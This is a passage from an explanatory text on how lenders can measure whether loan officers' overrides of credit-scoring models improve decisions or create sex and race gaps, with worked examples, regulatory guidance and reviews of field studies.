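Even if a model scores two groups equally well, a lender can treat them differently through overrides. Suppose 2,000 sole traders, half of them men and half women, are in rating grade 7, where the usual decision is to decline. The model is accurate for both groups, and 10% of each would default. The bank uses low-side overrides to approve 80 of the men but only 40 of the women.

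The gap in override rates is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about two to six points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 men and 100 women, eight overrides against four could easily be chance. To find the cause, the bank has to look at each step that leads to an override:

| Step | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in grade 7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loan officer asked for more information | 400 | 200 |
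| Applicant supplied evidence on a permitted ground | 100 | 50 |
| Analyst approved the override | 80 | 40 |

Men and women fare equally well once a loan officer has asked them for evidence. A quarter of each group supply suitable evidence, and the analysts approve 80% of those cases. The whole gap in approvals arises because the loan officers ask twice as many men as women. If they had asked 400 women and the other rates had stayed the same, the bank would have approved another 40 women.

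A review of completed override forms would miss this, because nobody fills in a form for an applicant who was never called. The bank should record whom its officers contact, or ask everyone in the grade the same questions. High-side overrides carry the same risk in reverse. If officers investigate women's successful applications more closely, they will find more reasons to refuse women, even if men's applications contain just as many.

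Whether a gap is justified depends on what caused it:

| Cause of the gap | Does it justify the gap? |
|---|---|
| Officers asked everyone the same questions, and more men had verified facts that lowered their risk | It can, if those facts predict repayment equally well for women |
| More men telephoned to complain about a refusal | No, because persistence is not evidence of repayment |
| Officers knew more of the men from a local business club | No, because this only determines whose good news the bank hears |
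| Officers believed that women default more often | No, because the scores are accurate for both groups, and the law forbids using sex in this way |

The legal position is less clear when officers follow a neutral rule. Suppose they call only applicants who have banked with the lender for at least five years, and fewer women than men meet that condition. This may be disparate impact, which NCLC (2026), a US consumer law organisation, describes as harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

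US lenders still may not call fewer women because of their sex, and an unexplained gap between men and women can help show that they do. EU law goes further by requiring lenders to justify a neutral rule that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage in access to services. The lender must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The five-year rule would be hard to defend because the model already uses the length of the customer relationship.

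### Does discretion widen the gaps?

Some of the clearest evidence that human discretion can widen racial gaps in lending comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, under which US lenders made government-backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. The lenders bore no credit risk, so a difference in default risk could not justify turning a firm away. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their loan processing. Reduced human bias explained only part of the increase, because automation also made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach new areas.

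Incentives can produce bias even when a lender wants none. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a high-cost lender in the UK that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. They compared applicants who had been narrowly approved. If the examiners had held everyone to the same standard, these borrowers would have been equally profitable whatever their group. Immigrants and older people were more profitable in the long run, which means that they had to meet a higher standard. The bias disappeared when the researchers instead used the short-term measure by which the lender judged its examiners, so the examiners had apparently done what their employer rewarded.

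Discretion seems to matter less in US mortgage lending. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that differences in recorded risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of it. Mortgage lenders rely heavily on automated underwriting systems and standard documents, so officers have less room for judgement than they do with small-business loans.

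Discretion could also narrow gaps between groups where the model has too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for historically underserved groups, mainly because their credit files contain less data. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approvals. A loan officer who collects rent receipts or supplier references from an applicant with a short credit file supplies some of the missing data. But the study did not test whether officers seek out this information for the applicants who need it most, and the bias towards male names in Jung's experiment is a reason not to assume that they will. A bank can make the extra questions automatic for every applicant with a short file, rather than leaving officers to decide whom to ask.

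## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

To find out whether overrides improve its decisions, a lender has to compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Checking that it treated every applicant alike and followed its override policy isn't enough, because it can do both and still lose money on its overrides. The lender can see whether a borrower repays when officers approve a loan the model would have declined, but not when they refuse one the model would have approved, since no loan was made.

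A hypothetical lender makes one-year loans of €100 to small traders. It receives 10,000 applications a year and uses a cut-off of 8%. Its loan officers make the overrides themselves.

### Counting overrides

Officers approve 200 of the 2,000 applicants the model places above the risk cut-off and decline 240 of the 8,000 it places within the cut-off. These overrides affect 4.4% of all applications, but that figure combines two very different kinds of decision.

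*Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, recommended a separate override rate for each direction. The low-side rate is the share of applicants failing the cut-off whom the lender approves, here 200 of 2,000, or 10%. The high-side rate is the share of applicants passing it whom the lender declines, here 240 of 8,000, or 3%. If 3,000 applicants failed the cut-off next year and officers approved 300, they would make 50% more low-side overrides but would be no more lenient, since the rate would still be 10%. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the bulletin along with other US guidance, but the 1997 definitions are still useful.

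Some lenders send applicants near the cut-off to an officer and leave these cases out of their override count. The OCC considered this inappropriate because it hides the decisions where judgement matters most. It advised treating the safer end of the review band as the cut-off when counting overrides. If officers review every applicant with a probability of default between 7% and 9%, approving a trader at 7.5% would count as a low-side override.

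Lenders should also count overrides by reason. The OCC separated overrides that follow a special rule set by management, those based on information the model lacks, and those based on "gut feeling". Overrides made under a rule for the lender's own employees, for example, involve no judgement about the individual, so including them would make it harder to tell whether judgement improves decisions.

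Finally, lenders should compare the people who make overrides. Article 172(3) of the CRR, as quoted by a bank in a question to the EBA, requires banks with approved capital models to assess the performance of the borrowers each person overrode. Such comparisons need many loans. Suppose ten equally skilled officers each approve 20 of the 200 low-side cases, and each loan has a 9% chance of default. One or two officers will probably have no defaults and another will have four or more, just by chance. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Shams and Nguyen, left out underwriters with fewer than 50 loans when comparing individuals' profits at a car lender.

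### A gain in accuracy that still loses money

A repaid loan earns this lender €4 and a default costs it €46. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit in euros is 4(1 − p) − 46p, or 4 − 50p. This is zero when p is 8%, which is why the lender's cut-off is there.

The 200 applicants whom officers approved against the model had an average PD of 14%. The officers thought the true figure was about 6%. A year later, 18 had defaulted:

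| | Defaults among 200 | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 28 | 14% |
| Actual result | 18 | 9% |
| Break-even | 16 | 8% |
| Officers' revised prediction | 12 | 6% |

The borrowers the officers approved defaulted less often than the model predicted. If all 200 really had a 14% risk, 18 or fewer defaults would occur only about 2% of the time. But overrides can do better than the model's estimate and still lose money. Here the lender earned €728 on the 182 good loans and lost €828 on the 18 defaults, a net loss of €100, or €0.50 per loan.

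The 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from roughly 5% to 13%. That range includes the break-even rate, so the lender can't tell whether these approvals make or lose money in the long run. To measure a default rate of 9% to within one percentage point, it would need about 3,100 such loans, or more than 15 years of overrides at the current pace.

Comparing the officers' prediction with the results shows that they were right to lower the PDs but lowered them too far. In log-odds, they subtracted about 0.9 when the results supported about 0.5. In its question to the EBA, the bank also described defaults falling between the PDs before and after overrides, and called this a distortion that lenders should correct. This lender could halve its officers' usual adjustment and see whether the next year's predictions fit better.

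Another test is to compare the officers' approvals with the 200 applicants just above the cut-off, whom the model would have approved if the lender had wanted 200 more loans. If their average PD was 8.3%, about 17 of them would be expected to default, against the officers' 18. So the officers may have done no better than a slightly looser cut-off, which would have taken no staff time. Comparing people with an algorithm at the same approval rate separates skill from leniency. The idea comes from research on bail, including *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023).

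Breaking the results down by reason can show where the money went:

| Reason for approval | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified cause of a past event | 90 | 12 | 5 | €1.22 |
| Incorrect or unrepresentative input | 50 | 7 | 4 | €0.00 |
| Usual relation does not hold | 60 | 9 | 9 | −€3.50 |

The officers seem to add information when they verify the cause of a late payment, but not when they argue that the model misreads a type of business. However, a gap this large between the two reasons would arise by chance about one time in 20, and more often when a lender compares several reasons to find the worst one. The sensible response is to require stronger evidence for the second reason and check it again on next year's loans.

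Profit is harder to measure on loans that run for several years. If the lender counts only finished loans, its sample will contain too many early defaults and early repayments. Jansen and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that each running car loan would default in each remaining month, and weighted the payments and recoveries accordingly. Defaults in their data were rare at first and peaked about 24 months after the loan began, so an override that looks good after a year may still carry most of its default risk.

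### Ranking before and after overrides

The lender can also ask whether overrides put borrowers in a better order. The AUC, the chance that a defaulter has a higher PD than a borrower who repaid, measures this. The lender calculates it twice on the same loans, once with the original PDs and once with the revised ones. Here are five loans:

| Borrower | Outcome | Original PD | Revised PD |
|---|---|---|---|
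| A | Defaulted | 10% | 10% |
| B | Defaulted | 4% | 4% |
| C | Repaid | 12% | 6% |
| D | Repaid | 5% | 5% |
| E | Repaid | 3% | 3% |

There are six pairs of one defaulter and one good payer. The original PDs rank three of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.50. Lowering C's PD to 6% puts C below A and raises the AUC to four out of six, or 0.67. If the officer had instead lowered A's PD to 4.5%, the AUC would have fallen to 0.33.

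Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), banks should compare the model's performance before and after output overrides, and correct how they use overrides if performance falls significantly. Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), overridden borrowers stay in the test sample with their final probabilities of default (PDs). A bank that follows only the ECB's instructions measures the combined performance of the model and the staff who override it. To separate the two, it needs a second calculation using the original PDs.

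The AUC has two weaknesses as a measure of overrides. First, when people override only a few ratings in a hundred, even excellent changes barely move the AUC for the whole portfolio, so the lender should also look at the overridden loans separately. Second, the loan book leaves out rejected applicants. A borrower with a PD of 14% appears in it only if an officer found a reason to approve the loan. Applicants with the same PD and no such reason are missing, though the model probably ranked them correctly. Their absence makes the model look worse than it is and the officers look better. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, warned that overrides can seriously compromise validation for reasons of this kind.

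### The loans that nobody made

The 240 applicants whom officers declined had an average PD of 5%. If the model was right, 12 of them would have defaulted and 228 would have repaid, so refusing them cost the lender €360 in lost profit. The refusals saved money only if at least 20 of the 240 would have defaulted. Nobody can know how many would have, because none of them received a loan.

This is the problem of selective labels. The lender sees repayment only for the applicants it chose to lend to. Without further assumptions, it can say only that the effect of the 240 refusals lies between a cost of €960, if everyone refused would have repaid, and a saving of €11,040, if they all would have defaulted.

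*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses applications to LendingClub from 2012. The lender had issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. Because the records don't show how many rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants could, from those records alone, be anything from 2% to 89%. The loan amounts were not directly comparable either, because a borrower's amount could reflect a reduction by the credit department, while a rejected applicant's was the amount requested.

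Selection also distorts tests of the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated a lending model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Human overrides, which exist to bring in information missing from the data, make this distortion harder to correct. A statistician can see a fixed rule for selecting borrowers, but as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a person may select on information that never enters the data.

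### Approving a random share

The cleanest remedy is to make some of the loans that officers would decline. An officer who proposes to decline an applicant who passed the model first records the decision and the reason. The software then approves one in four of these applicants at random, on normal terms. That gives 60 loans a year, or 180 in three years. If the model's predicted default rate of 5% is correct, about nine of the 180 will default. If the true rate is 10%, about 18 will, which would be very unlikely at 5%.

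In the first case the experiment would earn the lender about €270 in all, from loans it should have made anyway, and in the second it would cost about €180. Eighteen defaults would not prove that the refusals were profitable, since a true default rate of 8% would often produce as many, but they would show that the officers had noticed something the model missed.

The FDIC thought that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, would be too costly and might do harm. This objection is weaker for applicants who have already passed the model than for those above the cut-off, but the lender needs some loans above the cut-off as well. Its 18 defaults, against 28 predicted, may show that officers chose well, or that the model overstates the risk of everyone with a high PD. Only a random sample of similar applicants can separate these explanations. To distinguish a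 9% default rate from 14% reliably, the lender would need about 630 loans in each group, and it would lose about €1,900 on the random group. Some of those borrowers would also default on loans that neither the model nor an officer recommended. A lender might reasonably restrict such a test to small loans just above the cut-off.

### Letting chance decide who gets a human review

The lender can avoid loans that nobody recommended by randomising the process instead. It lets the model decide half of the year's applications alone and allows overrides in the other half:

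| | Model alone | Model with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loans made | 4,000 | 3,980 |
| Defaults | 160 | 157 |
| Good loans | 3,840 | 3,823 |
| Profit | €8,000 | €8,070 |

A refused application earns nothing in either group, so the lender knows each group's full profit. In this example, the officers' approvals lost €50 and their refusals saved €120. The total includes the benefit of the refusals even though the lender never observes whether those applicants would have repaid.

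*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this for people who decide with or without an algorithm's recommendation. A lender can make two kinds of error, approving a defaulter and refusing a good payer. The total number of good payers among applicants is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when the lender subtracts one group's errors from the other's. The difference in errors is therefore the difference in approved defaulters minus the difference in approved good payers. Here the officers approved 3 fewer defaulters and 17 fewer good payers than the model, so they made 14 more errors (−3 − (−17) = 14). They still earned more, because a default costs more than 11 times as much as a refused good loan, so a lender that counted both errors equally would wrongly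 conclude that the model did better.

The method gives an imprecise estimate. Chance alone would typically move the difference in profit by almost €900, far more than the €70, because thousands of loans on which the model and officers agree add noise but no information. Randomising only the disputed cases is far more efficient. The method also assumes that the applicant's behaviour doesn't depend on which process the lender used, which would be false if, for example, officers also coached borrowers on managing their cash.

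*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes experiments that randomise cases from those that randomise people or whole teams, and examines whether studies measure how effects change as people see more of the algorithm's output. An officer who sees the score for half of the files may learn from it and change how they judge the other half. Randomising whole branches avoids this, but few lenders have enough branches for a precise result.

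### Comparing lenient and strict officers

A lender that won't experiment may already have a natural experiment in its records. If officers receive applications more or less at random and differ in strictness, the lenient ones make loans that the strict ones would have refused. Suppose three groups of officers handle similar applicants from rating grade 6, all of whom passed the model:

| Officers | Approved, per 100 applicants | Default rate among approved | Defaults |
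|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 6.0% | 4.2 |
| Average | 80 | 6.5% | 5.2 |
| Lenient | 90 | 7.0% | 6.3 |
| Everyone approved (extrapolated) | 100 | 7.5% | 7.5 |

The default rate rises by half a percentage point for each ten extra approvals. If this trend holds, approving every applicant would lead to 7.5 defaults per 100. Of those defaults, 1.2 would be among the ten applicants the lenient officers refused, a rate of 12%, and 3.3 would be among the 30 the strict officers refused, a rate of 11%. Both rates are above the break-even rate of 8%, so even the strict officers' refusals appear to save money.

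Angelova and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation to study bail judges in a large US city. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. These figures can't be applied to loans, but the variation among judges shows why a lender should look at individual officers once it has enough cases.

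In Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have increased errors. The two studies differed in place, algorithm and how they measured performance. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and its extra errors were mainly recommendations of cash bail for people who would not have offended. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so harshness alone would not have made an algorithm look worse.

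The lender's calculation is valid only if officers receive similar applicants, which they don't if the bank sends difficult cases to its most experienced staff. Officers must also affect defaults only by approving or rejecting applicants, not by setting different terms. The line must also continue as expected beyond the most lenient officer. If the last ten applicants are the ones with obviously forged accounts, the true rate would be far above 12%. The assumption about the line matters less the closer the most lenient officers come to approving everyone.

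### Inferring how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long used a cheaper method called reject inference, in which they assign likely outcomes to rejected applicants and add those applicants to the data. For example, a lender might assume that 5% of rejected applicants with a predicted probability of default of 5% would have defaulted.

Assigning default rates to refused applicants can help a lender build a model, but it can't show whether overrides work, because the result depends on what the lender assumes about the officers' judgement. If the lender gives the 240 refused applicants the model's predicted rate of 5%, it assumes that the officers knew nothing useful. If it gives them a rate of 12% because officers refused them, it assumes that the officers were right.

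Standard statistical corrections, which typically give extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, have similar trouble. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the experts knew. For example, if officers refused every trader of a certain type, there are no similar accepted borrowers to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' judgement to fill these gaps where experts consistently agree. A lender would then treat applicants whom every officer would refuse as defaulters, which works only if the officers' shared opinion is sound and not a prejudice.

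A lender also cannot easily check its inferences about rejected applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) proposes an indirect test that uses only borrowers with known outcomes. The lender builds its scorecard with and without the inferred data, then checks whether the version with that data would turn away more of the borrowers who defaulted and fewer of those who repaid. This helps evaluate the scorecard, but the rejected applicants' outcomes remain unknown.

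*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. An earlier study, which shared an author with this one, had corrected for the missing outcomes of the other 5,780 applications. The 2026 paper reproduced that work and concluded that the data could not determine the bias the correction was meant to remove.

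### Retraining on loans that people selected

Overrides eventually become training data. Suppose last year's model gave a group of traders a PD of 12%. Officers approved only those with reassuring news that had a likelihood ratio of 0.6, such as the council's late payment to the bicycle shop. These borrowers defaulted at a rate of 7.6%, as the odds rule predicts. The lender then retrains its model on the loan book, which records the traders' inputs and outcomes but not the news. The new model therefore gives a PD of 7.6% to every trader with those inputs.

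The software now approves all of them automatically. Nobody checks for reassuring news any more, and most of these traders have none, so the lender loses about €2 on each loan if their true PD is still 12%. If an officer does find such news and applies the 0.6 again, the PD falls to 4.7%, but this counts the news twice because the model already absorbed it from earlier overrides. Boosted trees are especially prone to this, since they can isolate a small group that a scorecard would average with others.

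High-side overrides cause a similar error. In the grade 6 example, the strict officers' loans default at 6.0%, though 7.5% of all the applicants would have defaulted. A model trained on those loans will understate the risk of future applicants, and the error will matter most if the lender trusts the new model enough to stop reviewing applications.

These errors can accumulate over many rounds of lending. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) ran 100 simulations of 500 lending rounds, in which the borrowers accepted by each model were used to train the next. Models trained only on accepted applicants did worse on every measure than models trained on everyone. Reject inference recovered part of the loss, and labelling only some of the rejected cases was enough to achieve this. However, good overall accuracy may hide the damage. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reports a finding by Scarone and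 Baeza-Yates that reject inference methods can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall, the share of defaulters the model identifies, collapses. At the German bank, a model that predicted repayment for every accepted borrower would have been right 96% of the time and found no defaulters.

To avoid this, the lender has to know which loans people selected and why. A complete override record already gives the reason, the original PD and the model version. For retraining, the lender also needs the original inputs and a separate flag for any loan it approved at random. If it also records the verified fact as an input, the model can learn that 7.6% applies with the reassuring news and 12% or more without it. Deleting the overridden loans without replacing them would leave the model almost no borrowers above the cut-off to learn from, and randomly approved loans are the best replacement.

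Banks also need old overrides to calibrate the probability of default for each grade. One bank told the EBA that it couldn't apply past overrides to a new model because analysts had made them in response to the old model's inputs and weights. The EBA replied that calibration should generally still use the grades after overrides, and that corrected inputs should stay corrected if the new model uses them. If the old grades are missing or no longer fit, the bank must record a deficiency, adjust its estimates where it can and add a margin of conservatism.

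Models that update themselves need closer monitoring because they can learn from repeated overrides without anyone deciding that they should. The ECB expects banks to prevent material changes from taking effect automatically and to notice when a series of small updates adds up to a large one.

### When override rates rise

Suppose the lender's low-side override rate climbs from 10% to 16% in a year. Supervisors tend to treat frequent overrides as a reason to question the model, but officers may equally have become too willing to approve loans. The lender should first rule out harmless causes, such as a new product or more applicants just above the cut-off. The OCC and the FDIC also accepted a temporary rise while staff got used to a new system.

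If the rise persists, loans that nobody overrode are the most useful evidence, because officers' decisions to change a PD can't have affected those results as directly:

| Evidence | Suggests a weak model | Suggests weak judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without overrides | Actual defaults differ from the PDs, especially for one type of firm | Actual defaults match the PDs |
| Loans with low-side overrides | Defaults are close to the officers' revised PDs | Defaults are close to the original PDs, or higher |
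| Who makes the extra overrides | Most officers | A few officers or one branch |
| Reasons | The same verifiable fact recurs | Reasons are vague or vary between similar files |
| Timing | Begins after a model update or a change in the economy | Rises before sales targets fall due |

If the cause is a weak model, the lender still has to find out what kind of repair it needs. The OCC described a model that had predicted 60 good borrowers for each bad one at a certain score. If the actual ratio falls to 30, and falls by the same proportion at every other score, the model still ranks borrowers correctly but its PDs are about half what they should be, which recalibration or an overlay will correct. If the ratios at high and low scores have instead moved closer together, the model has lost some of its ability to tell borrowers apart, and the lender may need a new one.

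The OCC noted that borrowers' quality often becomes clear only 18 to 24 months after a loan begins. In the meantime, the lender can ask experienced colleagues from another branch to review 100 recent overrides without seeing the officers' decisions. If the colleagues make the same changes for the same reasons, the lender should look for an input missing from the model. If they leave most of the scores unchanged, it should examine the officers' evidence and incentives. Agreement doesn't prove that either group is right, since both may misunderstand the model in the same way.

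## What field studies of lenders found

Few lenders have tested their overrides as rigorously as this, but several have let researchers examine what people add to a statistical model. The results seem to conflict. Suppliers who could adjust credit limits set by a machine had fewer late payers, while a US car lender earned about 10% more on loans a formula approved than on loans its staff approved. At a Chinese small-business lender, the value of the loan officers' changes depended on what they had learned about the borrower and the pressure they were under.

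### A slider for the credit limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with firms that sell goods on credit. A flour mill that delivers to a bakery and waits 30 days for payment is lending to the bakery, and economists call this loan trade credit. Such loans usually carry no interest, so the supplier mainly decides how much the customer may owe. The 428 suppliers in the study subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that combined their payment records with other data. Its neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

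In November 2018 the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for changing the recommended limit, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half still saw a fixed limit. These suppliers could lend more or less than the model recommended, but their employers often restricted this. The slider made it easier to depart from the recommendation because it changed the limit in the credit report that many employers required for approval.

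Before the experiment, the amounts suppliers lent differed from the recommended limits by about 51% on average. This gap then widened by about 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the other group. Total lending didn't grow, so the suppliers were moving credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

Their choices were good on average. Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more in the slider group. Customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by two to three points more, where the average score was 71 out of 100.

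The improvement came mainly from private firms with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media. This is probably because the suppliers knew most, relative to the model, about firms with little public information. Their notes support this explanation. In one, a customer promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start. Suppliers were also more likely to have written notes about the customers for whom their lending differed most from the model's recommendation.

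Discretion had the opposite effect on customers who bought from many competing suppliers, whose payments became worse in the slider group. However, that group's sales orders rose by 68% more than the other group's. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, in which case judging them only by late payments would treat a commercial decision as a mistake. The order data cover each supplier as a whole, so they can't show whether the extra orders came from these customers.

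The test lasted only two months, though that is less of a problem for trade credit, which suppliers renew frequently, than for a five-year bank loan. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. They also chose their subgroups without registering a plan in advance, though an automated search for the groups with the largest adjustments picked out similar customers. Both groups in the experiment could depart from the model, so the results compare more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine.

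Almost every supplier in the slider group departed further from the model in the first month. Some of them were probably seeing "broken legs" that weren't there, since so many were unlikely to have useful private information at once. The results show that the changes helped on average, but many individual changes could still have been bad.

### Replacing the underwriter with a formula

Jansen and colleagues studied one of the ten largest US car lenders. In 2013 the lender began randomly assigning each application to a human underwriter or to an automated system that decided alone. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans. The borrowers were risky, and nearly a quarter of the loans defaulted or were likely to.

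The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested. The automated system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of about 10%. The system charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, but its loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, so higher interest rates alone can't explain its advantage.

People and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the system did better on harder ones. Adjusted for other differences between loans, the system's advantage was 4.2 percentage points for borrowers with both a low credit score and heavy debts, and 1.8 points for everyone else.

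Part of the gap came from a rule that the underwriters had reason to exploit. The lender restricted risky borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate on them. But it competed with other lenders for each loan, and an underwriter could improve the chance of winning by keeping a risky loan just under the limit, where the rate was lower. The loans that people approved just below 125% went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. Within three years, these loans had defaulted about eight percentage points more often than the system's loans in the same range, and the system's profit advantage was 7.5 points.

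At a 2021 conference, the economist Sasha Indarte discussed the work of Jansen and colleagues and noted that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Indarte also questioned whether the poor results on complex loans proved that people struggle to weigh many facts. If complex loans are easier to manipulate, bad incentives could produce the same results.

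This experiment provides less evidence about overrides than its headline suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the underwriters worked from guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Jansen and colleagues explain that the "machine" was a regression equation, so it was closer to the bakery's old scorecard than to boosted trees. The study shows that a consistent formula can beat people who work without it and are paid for each contract, but it doesn't test whether the same people could have improved the formula's results by overriding a few of them.

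### What officers add to a recommendation

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a situation much closer to an override. A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang used an AI model to decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge enough to cover the highest risks, and partly because it wanted to lend to a wider range of small firms.

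The model, which uses boosted trees and more than 20,000 variables, recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour. The officer then makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the model recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months.

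In the December 2025 version of the paper, which covered 18,490 loans, the officers' terms earned less than the model's by an average of 0.5% of the loan amount. The officers did better than the model on 52% of loans but much worse on a few. In the April 2026 version, their average contribution is positive. The contribution varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so an average this close to zero can easily change sign with a change of method.

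An invented loan shows how the calculation works. To keep it simple, the example ignores any interest paid before a default:

| | Model's terms | Officer's terms | Officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 100,000 yuan at 18% | 150,000 yuan at 14% | |
| Borrower repays after a year | Earns 18,000 | Earns 21,000 | +2% of the officer's loan |
| Borrower defaults and the lender loses 30% | Loses 30,000 | Loses 45,000 | −10% of the officer's loan |

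An officer who lends more than the model recommends gains a little each time a borrower repays and loses a lot when one defaults. This could explain why the officers beat the model on most loans yet did worse on average in the earlier version. The calculation also assumes that the borrower would have behaved the same way under either set of terms, although a smaller loan at a higher rate might have been easier or harder to repay.

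A larger problem is that the model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. If the company had followed that advice, it would have neither made nor lost money on them. The paper instead compares the officers' profit with what the company would have earned by lending anyway, at the model's suggested amount and rate. The average therefore doesn't show whether the officers were right to approve these borrowers, which is the main question about a low-side override. It also doesn't cover the applicants whom officers refused, because of selective labels.

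The study is more useful for comparing the conditions under which officers did better or worse. The table shows how much officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each condition, in percentage points of the loan amount. The figures are from the December 2025 version of the paper, and the effects in the newer version are broadly similar in size.

| Condition | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
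|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.9 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote long comments | 26.9% | +0.5 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.4 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same town | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Officer set a rate no higher than the sales staff had suggested | 17.3% | −0.9 |
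| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 55.1% | −0.7 |
| Officer had little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.7 |
| Officer decided in the last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.6 |

The lawsuit notes resemble the hospital letter in the bakery's case. One officer noted that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. A model that counts lawsuits without recording who sued whom would overstate this client's risk.

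Referrals were associated with slightly better results, perhaps because someone had vouched for the borrower. Results were much worse when the officer and borrower shared a hometown, and Chen and colleagues suggest that officers were too lenient with people from their own town.

These are associations, and an officer already convinced that a borrower was sound may have both lent more and written a longer note. Randomly assigning applications makes comparisons between officers fairer but doesn't remove this problem, because each officer still chose what to ask and write down.

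### Changes that an algorithm could predict

Managers at the large US bank studied by Harding and Vasconcelos seem to have had almost no private information, since a machine-learning model could predict about 96% of their final ratings. If an algorithm can predict a manager's change to a rating from recorded facts, the manager may have known nothing beyond those facts.

Unchanged ratings account for only part of the 96%. On the bank's 15-grade scale, the scorecard's most common grade was 9. Managers left 7,671 of those ratings alone, and by one or two grades they worsened 3,133 and improved 1,304. Always guessing "no change" would have been right about 63% of the time in this group. To reach 96% overall, the algorithm must have predicted many of the changes too.

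A predictable change can still be a good one, as when a manager corrects for the scorecard's errors in a particular industry. The managers did seem to take the borrower's industry into account. The bank would do better to improve the scorecard than to keep paying people to make such corrections loan by loan.

The 96% may also understate how much the managers knew. The bank's 37,449 ratings covered only 4,414 customers, an average of more than eight each. Suppose a manager knows that a bakery owner's rich brother would rescue the business, and so improves the bakery's grade at every review. If some of those reviews are in the training data, the algorithm can learn that a firm with roughly the bakery's sales and assets gets a better grade. It will then predict the manager's next change without any data about the brother.

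The algorithms' results are consistent with this. The most accurate algorithm, a random forest, combines many decision trees and can isolate small groups of similar firms. A simpler regression, which can't do this as easily, matched only 53% of the ratings. The gap could mean that the forest identified individual customers, or that the managers followed complicated rules. The bank could find out which by testing the forest only on customers whose ratings were not used to train it.

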